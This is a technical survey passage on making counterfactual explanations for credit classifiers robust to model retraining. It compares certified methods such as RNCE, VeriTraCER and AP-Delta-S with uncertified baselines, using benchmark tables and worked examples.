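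The inner step is harder than the paper suggests. The program printed in the paper maximises the score where it should minimise it. It is also nonlinear because it multiplies unknown weights by unknown hidden values, although the paper calls it a MILP. The interval encoding described earlier avoids these products and gives the worst value of each unit. The bank can then choose weights within their intervals that produce those values.

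PROPLACE is complete under the same condition as RNCE, because the certified neighbours are in the region. The program can hold features such as sex fixed and restrict categorical features to valid categories. But fixing a feature can exclude all the certified neighbours, and then completeness is no longer guaranteed.

In a comparison on 50 refused applicants per dataset and 20 retrained networks, all the advice from both PROPLACE and the wrapped MILP method passed the check and was valid on every network. On home-equity credit data, the wrapped MILP method's advice was closer to the applicants' original data, at a distance of 0.044 against 0.057 for PROPLACE, but much less realistic. Its local outlier factor averaged 2.48, against 1.04 for PROPLACE. This factor compares how sparse the data are around a point and around its neighbours, and is near 1 for an ordinary point.

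### What certified advice costs in distance

In their 2024 benchmark, Jiang and colleagues compared eleven methods on four tabular datasets: adult (income), compas (reoffending), gmc (consumer credit) and heloc (home-equity credit). The networks had two hidden layers of 6 to 20 units. They drew 20 refused test inputs with each of five random seeds and tested the counterfactual explanations on 15 networks retrained from scratch, retrained without 1 per cent of the records, or fine-tuned. They used two radii. The smaller, tuned on retrained networks, was 0.02 on every dataset. The larger, measured from fine-tuning, ranged from 0.04 to 0.091.

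The table gives the results for the adult dataset, where the larger radius was 0.061. Two of the methods, RBR and ST-CE, are robust but uncertified. RBR models the accepted and refused inputs near the boundary as probability distributions and looks for advice that would still hold if those distributions shifted. ST-CE picks training points around which the network's scores are high and steady.

| Method | Valid after retraining | Certified, smaller radius | Certified, larger radius | Distance | Outlier factor |
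|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain MILP | 48.5% | 0% | 0% | 0.009 | 1.41 |
| Nearest accepted training point | 76.1% | 2% | 2% | 0.032 | 1.34 |
| RBR | 90.1% | 0% | 0% | 0.025 | 1.33 |
| ST-CE | 98.7% | 20% | 4% | 0.046 | 1.27 |
| ROAR | 100% | 100% | 94.8% | 0.877 | 12.5 |
| Wrapped MILP, smaller radius | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0.021 | 1.65 |
| RNCE, smaller radius | 100% | 100% | 4% | 0.057 | 1.32 |
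| Wrapped MILP, larger radius | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.051 | 2.91 |
| RNCE, larger radius | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.122 | 2.78 |

At the smaller radius, wrapping the MILP method doubles both its validity and its distance. ROAR also reaches 100 per cent validity, but its distance is about 40 times the wrapped method's, and its advice resembles nobody in the data. A proof can therefore make advice safer and also reduce the change it requires, because an exact check lets the search stop as soon as the advice passes, while ROAR has no such stopping point.

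The choice of base generator matters as much as the check. At the larger radius on the adult dataset, the wrapped gradient search never produced a certified counterfactual explanation, probably because gradient descent stops at local optima. The wrapped MILP method and RNCE always succeeded on all four datasets at both radii.

Starting from real records doesn't guarantee that RNCE gives typical advice. On the adult dataset, its outlier factor rose from 1.32 to 2.78 when the radius grew. The paper describes RNCE's plausibility as comparable at the two radii, which fits the other three datasets, where the factor stayed below 1.3. Adult is probably an exception because few of its training points pass the check at the larger radius, and those that do represent unusual people with extreme scores.

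The method also worked in smaller tests with three classes. On Californian house prices grouped into three bands, advice from the nearest training point was valid after retraining 18.1 per cent of the time. RNCE raised this to 100 per cent and increased the distance from 0.032 to 0.053.

### When the tests and the proof disagree

On gmc, all of RBR's advice was valid on all 15 retrained networks, but only 62 per cent of it passed the check at the smaller radius and none passed at the larger. On heloc, ST-CE's advice was also valid every time, but only 40 per cent passed at the smaller radius and none at the larger. In the comparison by Jiang, Lan and colleagues, RBR's advice on adult was valid on all 20 retrained networks, but none of it passed.

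For each rejected piece of advice, the box contains some model for which it fails, but ordinary retraining did not produce such a model in 15 or 20 attempts. More attempts might have done so, but results this consistent suggest that the certificate usually requires a larger margin than retraining makes necessary, which the applicant has to meet by making a larger change. Moving from the smaller radius to the larger more than doubled the wrapped MILP method's distance on the adult dataset, although its validity was already 100 per cent at the smaller radius. The test favoured the smaller radius, however, because the researchers had tuned that radius on networks retrained in two of the test's three ways.

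Advice that passes the check can still fail after retraining, as logistic regression on compas shows. The radius measured from fine-tuning was only 0.01. All of RNCE's advice passed at that radius, but only 86.1 per cent was valid on the retrained models, and with the line search only 78.1 per cent was. The certificate was correct, but some of the retrained models lay outside the box. A logistic regression has few weights, so the worst change within the box is not much worse than a typical one, which leaves little spare margin when the radius is too small. Certified advice for networks appears safe partly because networks have many weights.

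Kostrzewa and Zięba tested RNCE against eight kinds of model change on four datasets, and its average validity was at least 95 per cent in every combination. It beat the plain nearest-neighbour baseline discussed earlier, so the check does help select better training points. But BetaRCE, which samples possible future models and has no certificate over a box, kept validity above 91 per cent with shorter distances than RNCE on three datasets. The validity of RobX, another uncertified method, never fell below 99.4 per cent. A stricter setting for RobX raised its distance on heloc from 0.959 to 1.367 without making its counterfactuals noticeably more robust.

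### Run times

For 20 applicants on heloc, RNCE took about 33 seconds at the smaller radius and 671 seconds at the larger. Fewer training points pass at the larger radius, so RNCE solves more MILPs before it finds a point that passes. The wrapped MILP method checks only its own candidates and took 13 and 19 seconds at the two radii. ROAR took 2 seconds and RBR took 111. The wrapped version of Proto was the slowest method, at 16 and 24 minutes.

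A bank with many applicants can check its whole training set in advance and store only the points that pass. On heloc this took 44 seconds, and finding advice for 100 applicants then took about a thousandth of a second. On gmc, which has far more records, the advance check took 268 seconds, while handling 100 applicants one by one took only 4 seconds. For all roughly 15,500 refused people in the adult training data, checking in advance reduced the total time from 22 minutes to one. The bank must repeat the check each time it deploys a new model.

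These networks had at most 40 hidden units, and the hardness result of Marzari and colleagues suggests that large ones would take much longer. But RNCE doesn't need a MILP, because any sound bound keeps its certificates valid. A bank could run interval propagation first and use the solver only for points that remain undecided. If it skipped the solver altogether, the counterfactuals would be somewhat farther from the original inputs, because looser bounds reject more of the near neighbours.

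In the small demonstration that accompanies the software library *RobustX* (2025), RNCE took 3.9 seconds and PROPLACE took 12.9. Their distances were almost identical, and all the advice from both passed. Not all the advice from the wrapped MILP method passed, although the method had a perfect record in the 2024 benchmark. *A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) trains a generative model once, using the average score of an ensemble of sampled models, instead of running a separate search for each applicant. The bank can choose the required average score when it issues the advice, but it gets no proof over a box.

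### Who pays for the extra distance

Following certified advice takes the applicant more work, and much of the benefit goes to the bank. Jiang and colleagues point out that a mortgage provider could be liable if it rejects someone who did what it advised, and certified advice reduces that risk. An applicant gains nothing from the extra work if the original advice would have stayed valid after retraining anyway.

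The reply is that advice that fails costs her more, since she makes the whole change and is still refused. Dividing the average distance by the share of advice that remains valid gives a rough measure of the effort spent per successful applicant:

| Dataset | Plain MILP: distance | Plain MILP: valid after retraining | Plain MILP: distance per success | Wrapped, smaller radius: distance | Wrapped, larger radius: distance |
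|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| adult | 0.009 | 48.5% | 0.019 | 0.021 | 0.051 |
| compas | 0.019 | 25.6% | 0.074 | 0.035 | 0.096 |
| gmc | 0.016 | 63.3% | 0.025 | 0.022 | 0.032 |
| heloc | 0.014 | 22.0% | 0.064 | 0.031 | 0.049 |

The wrapped method's advice was valid at least 99.8 per cent of the time, so its distance needs no such adjustment. At the smaller radius, it takes less effort per success than the plain method on three datasets and slightly more on the adult dataset. At the larger radius, it takes less only on heloc. By this measure, the reply holds at the smaller radius but usually not at the larger one.

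The measure is somewhat unfair to the plain method. An applicant who follows the advice and is refused again by the new model is not back where she started, and may need only a small further change. But she has lost months, may have another refusal on her record, and may now need to change a different feature. Distance is also a poor stand-in for effort, because it treats equal changes on the scaled features as equally hard, whether they involve repaying a debt or staying longer in a job.

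Upadhyay and colleagues prove an upper limit on the extra cost of robust advice. One term in that limit is D√(ln(1/η)/2), where D is the greatest distance between any two inputs and η is the permitted chance that the limit fails. At η = 0.05, this term is 1.22D. If cost is measured by the same distance, no change can cost more than D, so the limit gives applicants little protection in practice.

A bank that has some idea of its next model can reduce the burden. Kayastha and Jabbari's method aims to keep the burden low both if a prediction of the new model is right and in the worst case if it is wrong, and it lets the bank set the balance between these aims. Kyaw and colleagues object that the method doesn't include a way to predict the new model. But the bank is in a better position to do this than the applicant, because it knows its retraining schedule and sees the new data first.

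## Training a classifier so that its explanations can be certified

A search can find certified advice only if some exists, and that depends on the model. Meyer, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Verified Training for Counterfactual Explanation Robustness under Data Shift*, illustrate this with three linear models that they take to be equally accurate. With the signs reversed, so that acceptance again means a score of at least 0, each model computes

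z = −x_1 + x_2 + b,

with a bias b of 1.5, 2 or 2.5. All three refuse an applicant at (4, 1). The radius is 2, so by the formula for logistic regression, advice x′ passes when z ≥ 2(‖x′‖_1 + 1).

| Bias | Present score at (4, 1) | Nearest certified advice | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | −1.5 | none | – |
| 2 | −1 | (0, 0) | 5 |
| 2.5 | −0.5 | (0, 0.5) | 4.5 |

The published results are correct if a score of exactly 0 counts as acceptance, because both pieces of advice score 0 in their worst models. With a bias of 1.5, no input can pass, because the box then contains a model with zero weights and a bias of −0.5, which rejects every input.

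The radius in this example is twice the size of the weights, which exaggerates the effect. At a radius of 0.1, all three models have certified advice, and the applicant must lower her first feature by 1.91, 1.45 and 1.00 respectively. Most of the difference does not come from certification, because she would have to lower it by 1.5, 1 and 0.5 just to be accepted by the current models. The third model is the most lenient and accepts everyone the other two accept. If it is as accurate as they are, half of the extra people it accepts default, and a lender usually loses more on a default than it earns on a repaid loan.

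### Training the classifier and the generator together

Meyer and colleagues propose making certifiability part of training. Their method, VeriTraCER, trains a classifier f alongside a generator g, a second network that turns a person's features x into advice x′. It extends CounterNet, an earlier system that trains such a pair without considering retraining. Each pass through the data has three steps:

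1. The generator produces advice for every person in the training data.
2. The classifier's weights change to reduce the classifier's loss.
3. The generator's weights change to reduce the generator's loss.

The two losses are

L_f = λ_1 × (accuracy loss) + λ_2 × (robustness loss)

L_g = λ_3 × (distance from x to x′) + λ_4 × (validity loss) + λ_2 × (robustness loss).

The accuracy loss compares the classifier's score for x with the true outcome. For a refused applicant, the validity loss is small when the current classifier f gives x′ a score near 1. The robustness loss is the largest value of (1 − f_m(x′))² over the models f_m in a set around f. Because the robustness loss is part of both training objectives, training can reduce it by moving x′ further past the decision boundary or by changing the classifier.

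The printed losses use the opposite of the true outcome as the target for the advice. If the model wrongly refused a creditworthy applicant, this would train the generator to produce another refusal. The later derivation uses the opposite of the model's decision, which is the sensible target.

A gradient search for the worst model in the set may miss it. VeriTraCER therefore replaces the robustness loss with an upper bound, computed from intervals for the weights, so that reducing the bound limits the true worst case. This approach, called certified training, requires bounds that change smoothly enough with the weights for gradient descent to work. Xu, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond*, had already built software that computes such bounds automatically for general network architectures. They applied it to uncertain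 weights as well as inputs, and used it to train a network whose loss provably changes little when its weights change slightly.

### Keeping only the models that still refuse the original application

The robustness loss covers what Meyer and colleagues call the multiplicity set. A model belongs to this set if its parameters are within δ of the current model's in every layer and it makes the same decision on x. Despite the name, the models in it need not be accurate.

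Interval bound propagation can't use the condition z(x) < 0, because it gives each weight its own range and the condition depends on all the weights together. CROWN-IBP, which combines interval propagation with linear bounds, can't use it either, because it bounds the score of one input at a time and so can't relate x′ to x. Both methods have to cover every model in the box of weight ranges, including models that would accept the original application.

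Simul-CROWN, the new bounding method in VeriTraCER, considers the two inputs together. For a refused applicant, it uses CROWN-IBP to find two linear expressions in the parameters θ such that, for every model in the box,

z(x) ≥ α·θ + β

z(x′) ≥ μ·θ + ν.

It then finds the smallest value of μ·θ + ν in the box subject to α·θ + β ≤ 0. Any model that refuses x has z(x) < 0, so its α·θ + β is negative too, and the minimisation includes it. Some models that accept x may also meet the linear condition, which can only make the result more cautious. If the minimum is at least 0, every model in the multiplicity set accepts x′. (The running text of the paper prints the same optimisation problem for both classes, but the theorem that follows it gives the right one for each.)

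For the model with bias 2 and the applicant at (4, 1), the advice is (−4, −1). Its lowest score over the whole box is −7, from the model with weights (1, 3) and bias 0. That model accepts the original application with a score of 7, so it is outside the multiplicity set. Any model that refuses the application has 4w_1 + w_2 < −b, so its score for the advice, −(4w_1 + w_2) + b, is more than 2b. The bias in the box is never negative, so this score is positive and the advice passes.

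VeriTraCER does the minimisation with a greedy procedure, because a linear-programming solver would be slow to run on every batch and would not supply the gradients that training needs. The procedure starts with the model in the box that gives x the lowest bound, then changes the weights that lower the score of x′ while raising the score of x. It makes the most efficient changes first and stops when the bound for x reaches 0. In the example, the first model has weights (−3, −1) and bias 0, and scores −13 on the application and 13 on the advice. Raising the first weight to 0.25 brings both scores to 0, so the procedure stops there. Because the procedure sorts the n parameters, its running time grows as n log n.

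The condition tightens the bound only if some weights affect the two scores in opposite directions. In a logistic regression whose features all run from 0 to 1, no weight does, because lowering a weight can't raise either score. The worst model for x′ therefore also classifies x as refused, and Simul-CROWN gives the same bound as CROWN-IBP.

Leaving out models that accept the original application also weakens the certificate. The model with weights (1, 3) accepts the applicant at (4, 1) but refuses her at (−4, −1). If the bank adopts that model after she has followed the bank's advice, she is refused, whereas she would have been accepted if she had changed nothing. The weaker certificate suits an applicant who can learn the new model's decision on her original application before acting. An applicant who has already made the change needs a certificate that every model in the box accepts her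 changed application.

### How much advice passed, and how much of it lasted

Meyer and colleagues certified advice on three datasets: HELOC (home-equity credit, 9,871 people), TC (Taiwanese credit cards, 30,000 people) and OULA (online courses, 32,593 students). They set each layer's radius to a fixed fraction κ of the size of that layer's weights.

If the radius scales with the weights, training cannot pass the check just by making the weights larger. For example, multiplying the model with bias 1.5 by ten gives weights (−10, 10) and bias 15. Every decision stays the same, but at a fixed radius of 2 the applicant at (4, 1) now has certified advice at (1.75, 1). With a proportional radius, the box would also grow tenfold and the advice would fail the check.

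The paper doesn't state the value of κ, so its certified shares can't be compared with those found at radii of 0.02 or 0.061 in the search benchmarks. The comparison methods are CounterNet, ROAR and SNS, which looks for counterfactuals in regions where the classifier's score changes slowly. For the last two columns, the researchers trained ten models, with different seeds or with a different 1 per cent of the records removed, and tested each model's advice on the other nine.

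| Dataset | Method | Certified | Valid with a new seed | Valid with 1% of records removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC | VeriTraCER | 70.2% | 93% | 86% |
| HELOC | CounterNet | 26.3% | 92% | 91% |
| HELOC | ROAR | 0% | 88% | 88% |
| HELOC | SNS | 0% | 90% | 94% |
| TC | VeriTraCER | 81.1% | 88% | 97% |
| TC | CounterNet | 0% | 82% | 96% |
| TC | ROAR | 0% | 44% | 88% |
| TC | SNS | 0% | 98% | 100% |
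| OULA | VeriTraCER | 97.0% | 94% | 96% |
| OULA | CounterNet | 0% | 92% | 97% |
| OULA | ROAR | 0% | 93% | 95% |
| OULA | SNS | 0% | 80% | 90% |

The paper's conclusion describes the certified share as "typically over 90%", but this is true only of OULA. On HELOC, the share also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 17 percentage points.

Training for certificates clearly increased the share of advice that was certified, but it had little effect on how much advice survived retraining. On OULA, the certified share rose from 0 to 97 per cent, while validity rose by two points under a new seed and fell by one after records were removed. On TC, none of SNS's advice was certified, but it survived retraining more often than VeriTraCER's. Most of these retrained models were probably outside the certified set. A new seed can reorder the hidden units even when training penalises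 large weights, which undermines Meyer and colleagues' assumption that retraining from scratch with such a penalty stays within δ.

Fine-tuning on shifted data is a fairer test, because it starts from the present weights. On CTG, a dataset of fetal heart rate recordings, training used normal and suspect recordings, and fine-tuning added pathological ones to the suspect class. On WHO, a dataset of national life expectancy figures, fine-tuning added data from 2012 onwards to the earlier years. After fine-tuning, 98.7 per cent of VeriTraCER's explanations on CTG were still valid, compared with 98.1 per cent for CounterNet, 57.0 for ROAR and 40.7 for SNS. On WHO the figures were 99.5, 96.7, 88.4 and 84.6 per cent. VeriTraCER and CounterNet, which train a generator with the classifier, did much better than ROAR and SNS, which search for explanations afterwards. Certified training accounts for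 only the difference between VeriTraCER and CounterNet, which was 0.6 percentage points on CTG and 2.8 on WHO.

The experiments don't show whether certified training is necessary. ROAR and SNS found no certified advice for the ordinary models, but they don't check their advice over a box, so certified advice may still have existed. In the benchmark described earlier, RNCE and the wrapped MILP method always found certified advice for networks trained in the usual way, but nobody ran them on VeriTraCER's datasets at its radii.

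Nor did the tighter bound bring a consistent gain. Meyer and colleagues repeated the training with each of the three bounds and used Simul-CROWN for the final check every time. The table gives the certified share, with the classifier's accuracy in brackets:

| Dataset | Trained with intervals | Trained with CROWN-IBP | Trained with Simul-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC | 74.6% (74.2%) | 72.1% (74.2%) | 78.8% (73.8%) |
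| TC | 90.2% (81.2%) | 87.2% (81.3%) | 81.3% (80.6%) |
| OULA | 88.0% (92.9%) | 96.8% (93.0%) | 97.0% (92.9%) |

The HELOC figure for Simul-CROWN differs from the 70.2 per cent in the main results, and the paper does not explain why. On TC, plain intervals gave more certified explanations and a more accurate classifier. A looser bound requires a larger margin during training, which may leave some margin to spare when a tighter bound is used for the final check.

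### What the bank and the applicant give up

Meyer and colleagues give no accuracy figure for the same classifier trained in the usual way, so the loss of accuracy is unknown. It is probably small on HELOC. Kostrzewa and Zięba trained ordinary networks on a smaller version of that data and got a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two classes) of about 73 per cent. Meyer and colleagues also don't report how many decisions their training changed. A person refused only by the certifiable model loses a loan so that the advice given to other people can be guaranteed.

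Applicants must also change more to follow certified advice. On HELOC, the average distance was 0.099, about three times ROAR's 0.032, and the advice changed about 18 of the 22 features, compared with about six for ROAR. Most of the increase comes from the joint generator rather than the certificates, since CounterNet's advice was slightly further away, at 0.107, and changed nearly as many features.

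Training took 14 minutes on HELOC, 45 minutes on TC and three hours on OULA, which is 15 to 23 times as long as usual. The bank recovers some of this time later, because the generator produces advice in less than a thousandth of a second, while ROAR and SNS take about three to six seconds per person. However, the generator offers each person only one piece of advice, and on HELOC three in ten of these failed the check. The bank could still run one of the slower searches on the trained classifier for those people.

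The bank also has to repeat the process whenever it updates the model. Suppose it uses the linear model with bias 2.5 and an update lowers the bias to 1.5. The new model is inside the old box, so it accepts everyone who followed certified advice. But the bank can't give certified advice to later applicants, because the box around the new model contains a model that refuses everybody.

Training can also target properties of explanations other than certificates over weights. *Counterfactual Training* (2026) trains classifiers so that their explanations are plausible and respect limits on what people can change.

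### Whether certified training can cover retraining

Compressing a network is an easier problem of the same kind. Quantisation saves memory by rounding each weight to the nearest of a few permitted values. If those values are q apart, no weight moves by more than q/2, so the rounded network always lies in a weight box of that radius. In *Certifiably Quantisation-Robust training and inference of Neural Networks*, Dang, Wicker and colleagues (2025) used interval bound propagation during training to limit the damage from rounding inputs, weights and hidden values. They obtained useful guarantees of accuracy for several networks that classify small images.

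Xu and Singh (2025), in *Compression Aware Certified Training*, also train for quantisation, but they use gradients to search the box for a bad set of weights instead of computing a bound that covers every set in it. This gives training a more precise target than a loose bound would, but proves nothing about weights the search did not try.

Rounding weights to 256 evenly spaced values between −1 and 1 changes each weight by at most about 0.004, which is the radius. Kostrzewa and Zięba found that the largest weight change after a single pass through new data was between 0.007 and 0.05. Between networks trained from different starting weights on resampled data, it was between 0.62 and 0.96, at least 150 times the rounding radius. At those radii, the method of Marzari and colleagues, which checks a random sample of the box, found no advice for any of the applicants tried. Success with rounding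 therefore supports certified training for small updates but not for training from scratch.

A bank that only fine-tunes its model can instead limit its updates so that the certificate stays valid. In *Provably Safe Model Updates*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025) start from a trained model and look for the largest box of weight values in which a requirement provably holds. The box gives each weight an interval, and the intervals can differ in width. After every update, they move any weight that has left its interval back to the nearest end, so the guarantee holds whatever the new data contain. Their requirement was accuracy on the original task, but a bank could require the model to accept every applicant who follows advice that the bank has issued and not yet honoured.

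Confining the weights to a box makes the model less flexible, and the largest box is not always the most useful one. In an experiment on handwritten digits, the search widened the intervals of weights that hardly mattered and left almost no interval for those that the next task needed. Accuracy on that task was 20 per cent, but rose to 73 per cent when the researchers used a sample of the new data to decide which weights could move and froze the other 82.5 per cent. A bank that can guess what its next data will look like could choose its box in the same way.

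Loose interval bounds also limit this method in large networks, where uncertainty in the early layers loosens the bounds most. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues therefore updated only the final linear layer of their larger image model and of their classifiers built on language models. The exact formula for logistic regression applies to that layer.

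## Guarantees that hold for most retrained models

A worst-case certificate fails if even one model in the weight box would reject an applicant who followed the advice, however unlikely the bank is to train that model. A probabilistic guarantee ensures only that at least a given share of future models would approve the applicant. This lets the bank recommend smaller changes, but it has to assume something about how likely each future model is.

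The two guarantees can differ widely, as in the earlier linear model with 100 features of size 1. Its score can fall by 100δ in the worst case. If the weights instead change independently and uniformly at random between −δ and δ, the change in score has a standard deviation of √(100/3) × δ, or about 5.8δ. Advice that scores 30δ in the present model therefore fails the worst-case check, although the score falls by more than 30δ, which is over five standard deviations, in fewer than one in ten million such models.

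For this advice, an exact certificate can cover a radius of at most 0.3δ. A sample of about 1,400 random models would typically contain no refusal until the radius reached about 1.6δ. The gap widens in larger models because the worst change grows in proportion to the number of such features, n, while the typical change grows in proportion to √n.

A random sample is unreliable if retraining moves the weights in the same direction. Suppose defaults rise and retraining lowers every weight by 0.31δ. The score falls by 31δ and the new model refuses the applicant, although each weight has moved less than a third of the permitted distance.

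### Sampling models from the box

Because the exact check is NP-complete, Marzari and colleagues propose a sampling method, AP-Delta-S. Its basic test draws n models at random from the box and passes the advice if all n accept it.

The sample size follows from a short calculation. If a share q of the models in the box accept the advice, n independent draws all accept it with probability q^n. Advice with a share below R therefore passes with a probability of less than R^n, so a pass gives confidence 1 − R^n that the share is at least R. For a confidence of α, the bank needs

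n ≥ ln(1 − α) / ln R.

With R = 0.995 and α = 0.999 the right-hand side is 1,378.1, so the test needs 1,379 models. (Marzari and colleagues round down to 1,378. They also give the share of models that may refuse as 0.05, when it should be 0.005.)

The formula doesn't depend on the size of the network. At the same confidence, the bank needs to test 66 models to show that at least 90 per cent of retrained models would accept, and 6,905 to show that at least 99.9 per cent would. If it tests only ten models and all accept, it can be 95 per cent confident only that at least 74 per cent of retrained models would.

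The confidence applies to the test, not to any one piece of advice. Each piece of bad advice has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing, but if nearly all the candidates are bad, much of the advice that passes may be bad too.

AP-Delta-S uses this test to look for the largest radius that the advice can withstand:

1. Test the advice at a radius of 0.0001. If any sampled model refuses, return 0.
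2. Double the radius until a sampled model refuses.
3. Test the midpoint between the largest radius that passed and the smallest that failed, and repeat until the two are within 0.0001.
4. Return the largest radius that passed.

If no model within a given radius refuses, a sample drawn from that radius cannot contain a refusing model. So if the exact worst-case radius is at least 0.0001, the radius found by sampling is never more than 0.0001 below it, and it is usually well above.

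A search that ends near 0.115 tests 22 radii. This takes about 30,000 passes through the network, far less work than a MILP on a large network, and it suits any architecture. But the advice could pass by luck at any of the 22 radii. Adding up these chances of error lowers the confidence in the final radius from 99.9 per cent to about 97.8 per cent. Drawing 1,995 models at each radius would restore it to 99.9 per cent.

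The bank could instead test its final advice on a fresh sample of models, as Kostrzewa and Zięba did. On the Wine Quality dataset, nearly every request produced advice that passed the original test, but only 78 per cent produced advice that also passed on the fresh sample. Advice that failed the second time was not necessarily bad. Even if advice works under 99.98 per cent of models, about a quarter of samples of 1,378 models will include at least one under which it fails.

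Marzari and colleagues checked the guarantee on the small random network whose box they had split into parts. They had chosen the radius, 0.115, by running AP-Delta-S with R = 0.9 and 100,000 samples. Splitting the box showed that the counterfactual could fail for at most 8 per cent of it, within the 10 per cent allowed. The check was lenient, since 100,000 samples without a failure already give 99.9 per cent confidence that the counterfactual fails for no more than 0.007 per cent of the models.

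### How much shorter the advice becomes

To find counterfactual explanations, Marzari and colleagues used Jiang and colleagues' wrapped MILP generator but replaced its worst-case check with the sampling test. They generated 50 explanations for each of four datasets and tried them on one retrained network per dataset.

| Dataset | Radius | Largest weight change in retraining | Worst-case check: distance | Worst-case check: valid | Sampling: distance | Sampling: valid |
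|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.11 | 0.27 | 0.212 | 100% | 0.077 | 100% |
| Air pollution | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.059 | 100% | 0.042 | 100% |
| Small business loans | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.018 | 100% | 0.009 | 100% |
| German credit | 0.05 | 1.28 | 0.031 | 100% | 0.028 | 94% |

Sampling reduced the distance by 10 to 64 per cent. It also made the advice more typical of the data. On the diabetes dataset, every recommended input was an inlier, whereas about three-quarters were outliers with the worst-case check. But every network was outside its box after retraining, so neither guarantee applied. The validity figures are also weak evidence, because they come from only one retrained network per dataset. On German credit, validity was 94 per cent, so three in 50 applicants who followed the advice would still have been refused.

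### Whether retrained models resemble random samples

Benchmark results suggest that guarantees based on small updates do not hold for many retrained models. Kostrzewa and Zięba set the radius for AP-Delta-S from ten small updates to each network, then tested its counterfactual explanations on eight kinds of model change. On the Breast Cancer dataset, the explanations were valid 94 per cent of the time after random changes to the weights, but only 11 per cent after training with a new seed and 16 per cent after a change of architecture.

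Surviving random changes is an easy test. The plain gradient search of Wachter and colleagues has no protection against retraining, yet on the same dataset its advice was valid 96 per cent of the time after random changes and 50 per cent of the time with a new seed. It did better than AP-Delta-S because it happened to move people further, by 1.157 on average against 0.689. AP-Delta-S gave the closest advice on all four datasets, and on this one it stopped too near the boundary.

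Across the eight kinds of change, its advice was valid on average 58.5% of the time on Breast Cancer, 83.5% on Diabetes, 95.7% on Wine Quality and 94.7% on HELOC. The radii were below 0.01 on the first two datasets and between 0.034 and 0.05 on the other two. A larger radius requires a larger margin, which probably explains part of the difference.

Independent random changes to the weights mostly cancel out in the score, while training moves all the weights to reduce the same loss. The benchmark provides less evidence about fine-tuning, the case that best suits a weight box, because it covered only random changes and networks trained from scratch.

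### Limiting the scores instead of the weights

A network trained from a new seed usually lies far outside any useful box, even when it makes much the same decisions. Hamman, Noorani and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Counterfactual Explanations for Neural Networks With Probabilistic Guarantees*, therefore let the weights move freely and restrict the scores. Let m be the present model and M the new one, which is random because training is. They call a change naturally occurring if it meets three conditions:

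- At every input x, the average of M(x) over the possible new models equals m(x).
- No model's score changes by more than γ per unit of distance between inputs. The number γ is called a Lipschitz constant.
- The variance of M(x) is small wherever x resembles the data.

Swapping two hidden units satisfies all three conditions because it leaves every score unchanged. A downturn that makes the bank stricter with everyone violates the first.

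To judge a piece of advice x, they draw k random neighbours x_1, …, x_k from a normal distribution centred on x, with standard deviation σ in each feature. The stability of x is the average of

m(x_i) − γ‖x − x_i‖

over the neighbours, where ‖x − x_i‖ is the straight-line distance. Stability is high when the present model gives high scores all around x and no model's score can change steeply. Their theorem gives a lower limit on the new model's score:

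P(M(x) ≥ stability − ε) ≥ 1 − exp(−kε² / (8(γ + γ_m)²σ²)),

where γ_m is the Lipschitz constant of the present model. If the stability is at least 0.5 + ε, the new model accepts the advice with at least this probability.

The Lipschitz condition gives M(x) ≥ M(x_i) − γ‖x − x_i‖ for each neighbour, so the inequality also holds on average over the neighbours. The bank doesn't know M(x_i), so the proof then replaces it with m(x_i). The resulting error is the average of m(x_i) − M(x_i) over the sampled neighbours, which gets close to the average over all possible neighbours as k grows. The theorem assumes that this overall average is smaller than some ε′ for every new model, with ε greater than 2ε′.

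The guarantee depends mostly on that assumption. With γ + γ_m = 1, σ = 0.1, ε = 0.05 and k = 1,000, the theorem gives a chance of failure of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴. Doubling the number of neighbours squares this figure, even though the bank knows nothing more about retraining. The probability covers only the random choice of neighbours. It leaves out the risk that retraining breaks the assumption by changing the model's average score around x by 0.025 or more.

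*Robust Algorithmic Recourse Under Model Multiplicity With Probabilistic Guarantees* (Hamman, Noorani and colleagues, 2024) replaces this assumption with a limit α on the average variance of the new models' scores near x. With many neighbours, the guarantee is then close to 1 − α/ε², or 90 per cent if α = 0.001 and ε = 0.1. This figure is more believable, but it depends on how much retraining changes the scores. In Kostrzewa and Zięba's benchmark, a new seed changed scores on test data by 0.036 on average, so the mean squared change was at least 0.0013. With α at that level and the same ε, the guarantee would be at most 87 per cent.

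Cantelli's inequality gives a simpler guarantee under the same assumptions. If the scores at x average m(x) with variance ν, the chance of a score at least t below that average is at most ν/(ν + t²). For advice that scores 0.7, with t = 0.2 and ν = 0.001, the chance of refusal is at most 0.001/0.041, or 2.4 per cent. This bound doesn't use neighbours or γ, but the bank would have to train several models to estimate ν.

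The condition on averages is doubtful for advice near the decision boundary. If the new models' scores there averaged just over 0.5, about half of the models should accept, unless the scores were heavily skewed. But when Hamman and colleagues trained 50 networks with new seeds, the nearest acceptable inputs, by straight-line distance, were valid only 13.5 per cent of the time on HELOC, 26.6 per cent on German credit and 19.7 per cent on heart-rate recordings. This is probably because the search for the nearest acceptable input tends to find inputs that the present network scores higher than other networks trained in the same way do.

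No guarantee can cover every model that behaves like the present one. Hamman and colleagues point out that for any piece of advice, there is another model that agrees with the present one almost everywhere but rejects the point the advice recommends. Tampering with the training data could produce such a model, and the condition on averages doesn't account for deliberate targeting.

### T-Rex and its working measure

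The stability measure is hard to use as defined. γ is usually unknown, and the 2024 paper proves that the number of neighbours needed to estimate stability accurately has a lower limit with the number of features as an exponent. The penalty for distance also grows with the number of features. With 40 features and σ = 0.1, neighbours are about 0.63 from x on average, so γ must be below about 0.8 for advice to have a stability of at least 0.5, even if all its neighbours have perfect scores. A logistic regression with 40 weights of size 0.5 already has a γ of 0.79.

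Hamman and colleagues therefore replace γ‖x − x_i‖ with |m(x) − m(x_i)|, the actual difference between the two scores. A neighbour that scores above x then contributes m(x), and one that scores below x contributes m(x) minus twice the difference. For example, if x scores 0.8 and its neighbours score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, they contribute 0.8, 0.8 and 0.4, and the relaxed stability is the mean of these, 0.67. They acknowledge that this version has no guarantee. It uses only the present model's scores, which don't show how much retraining changes them.

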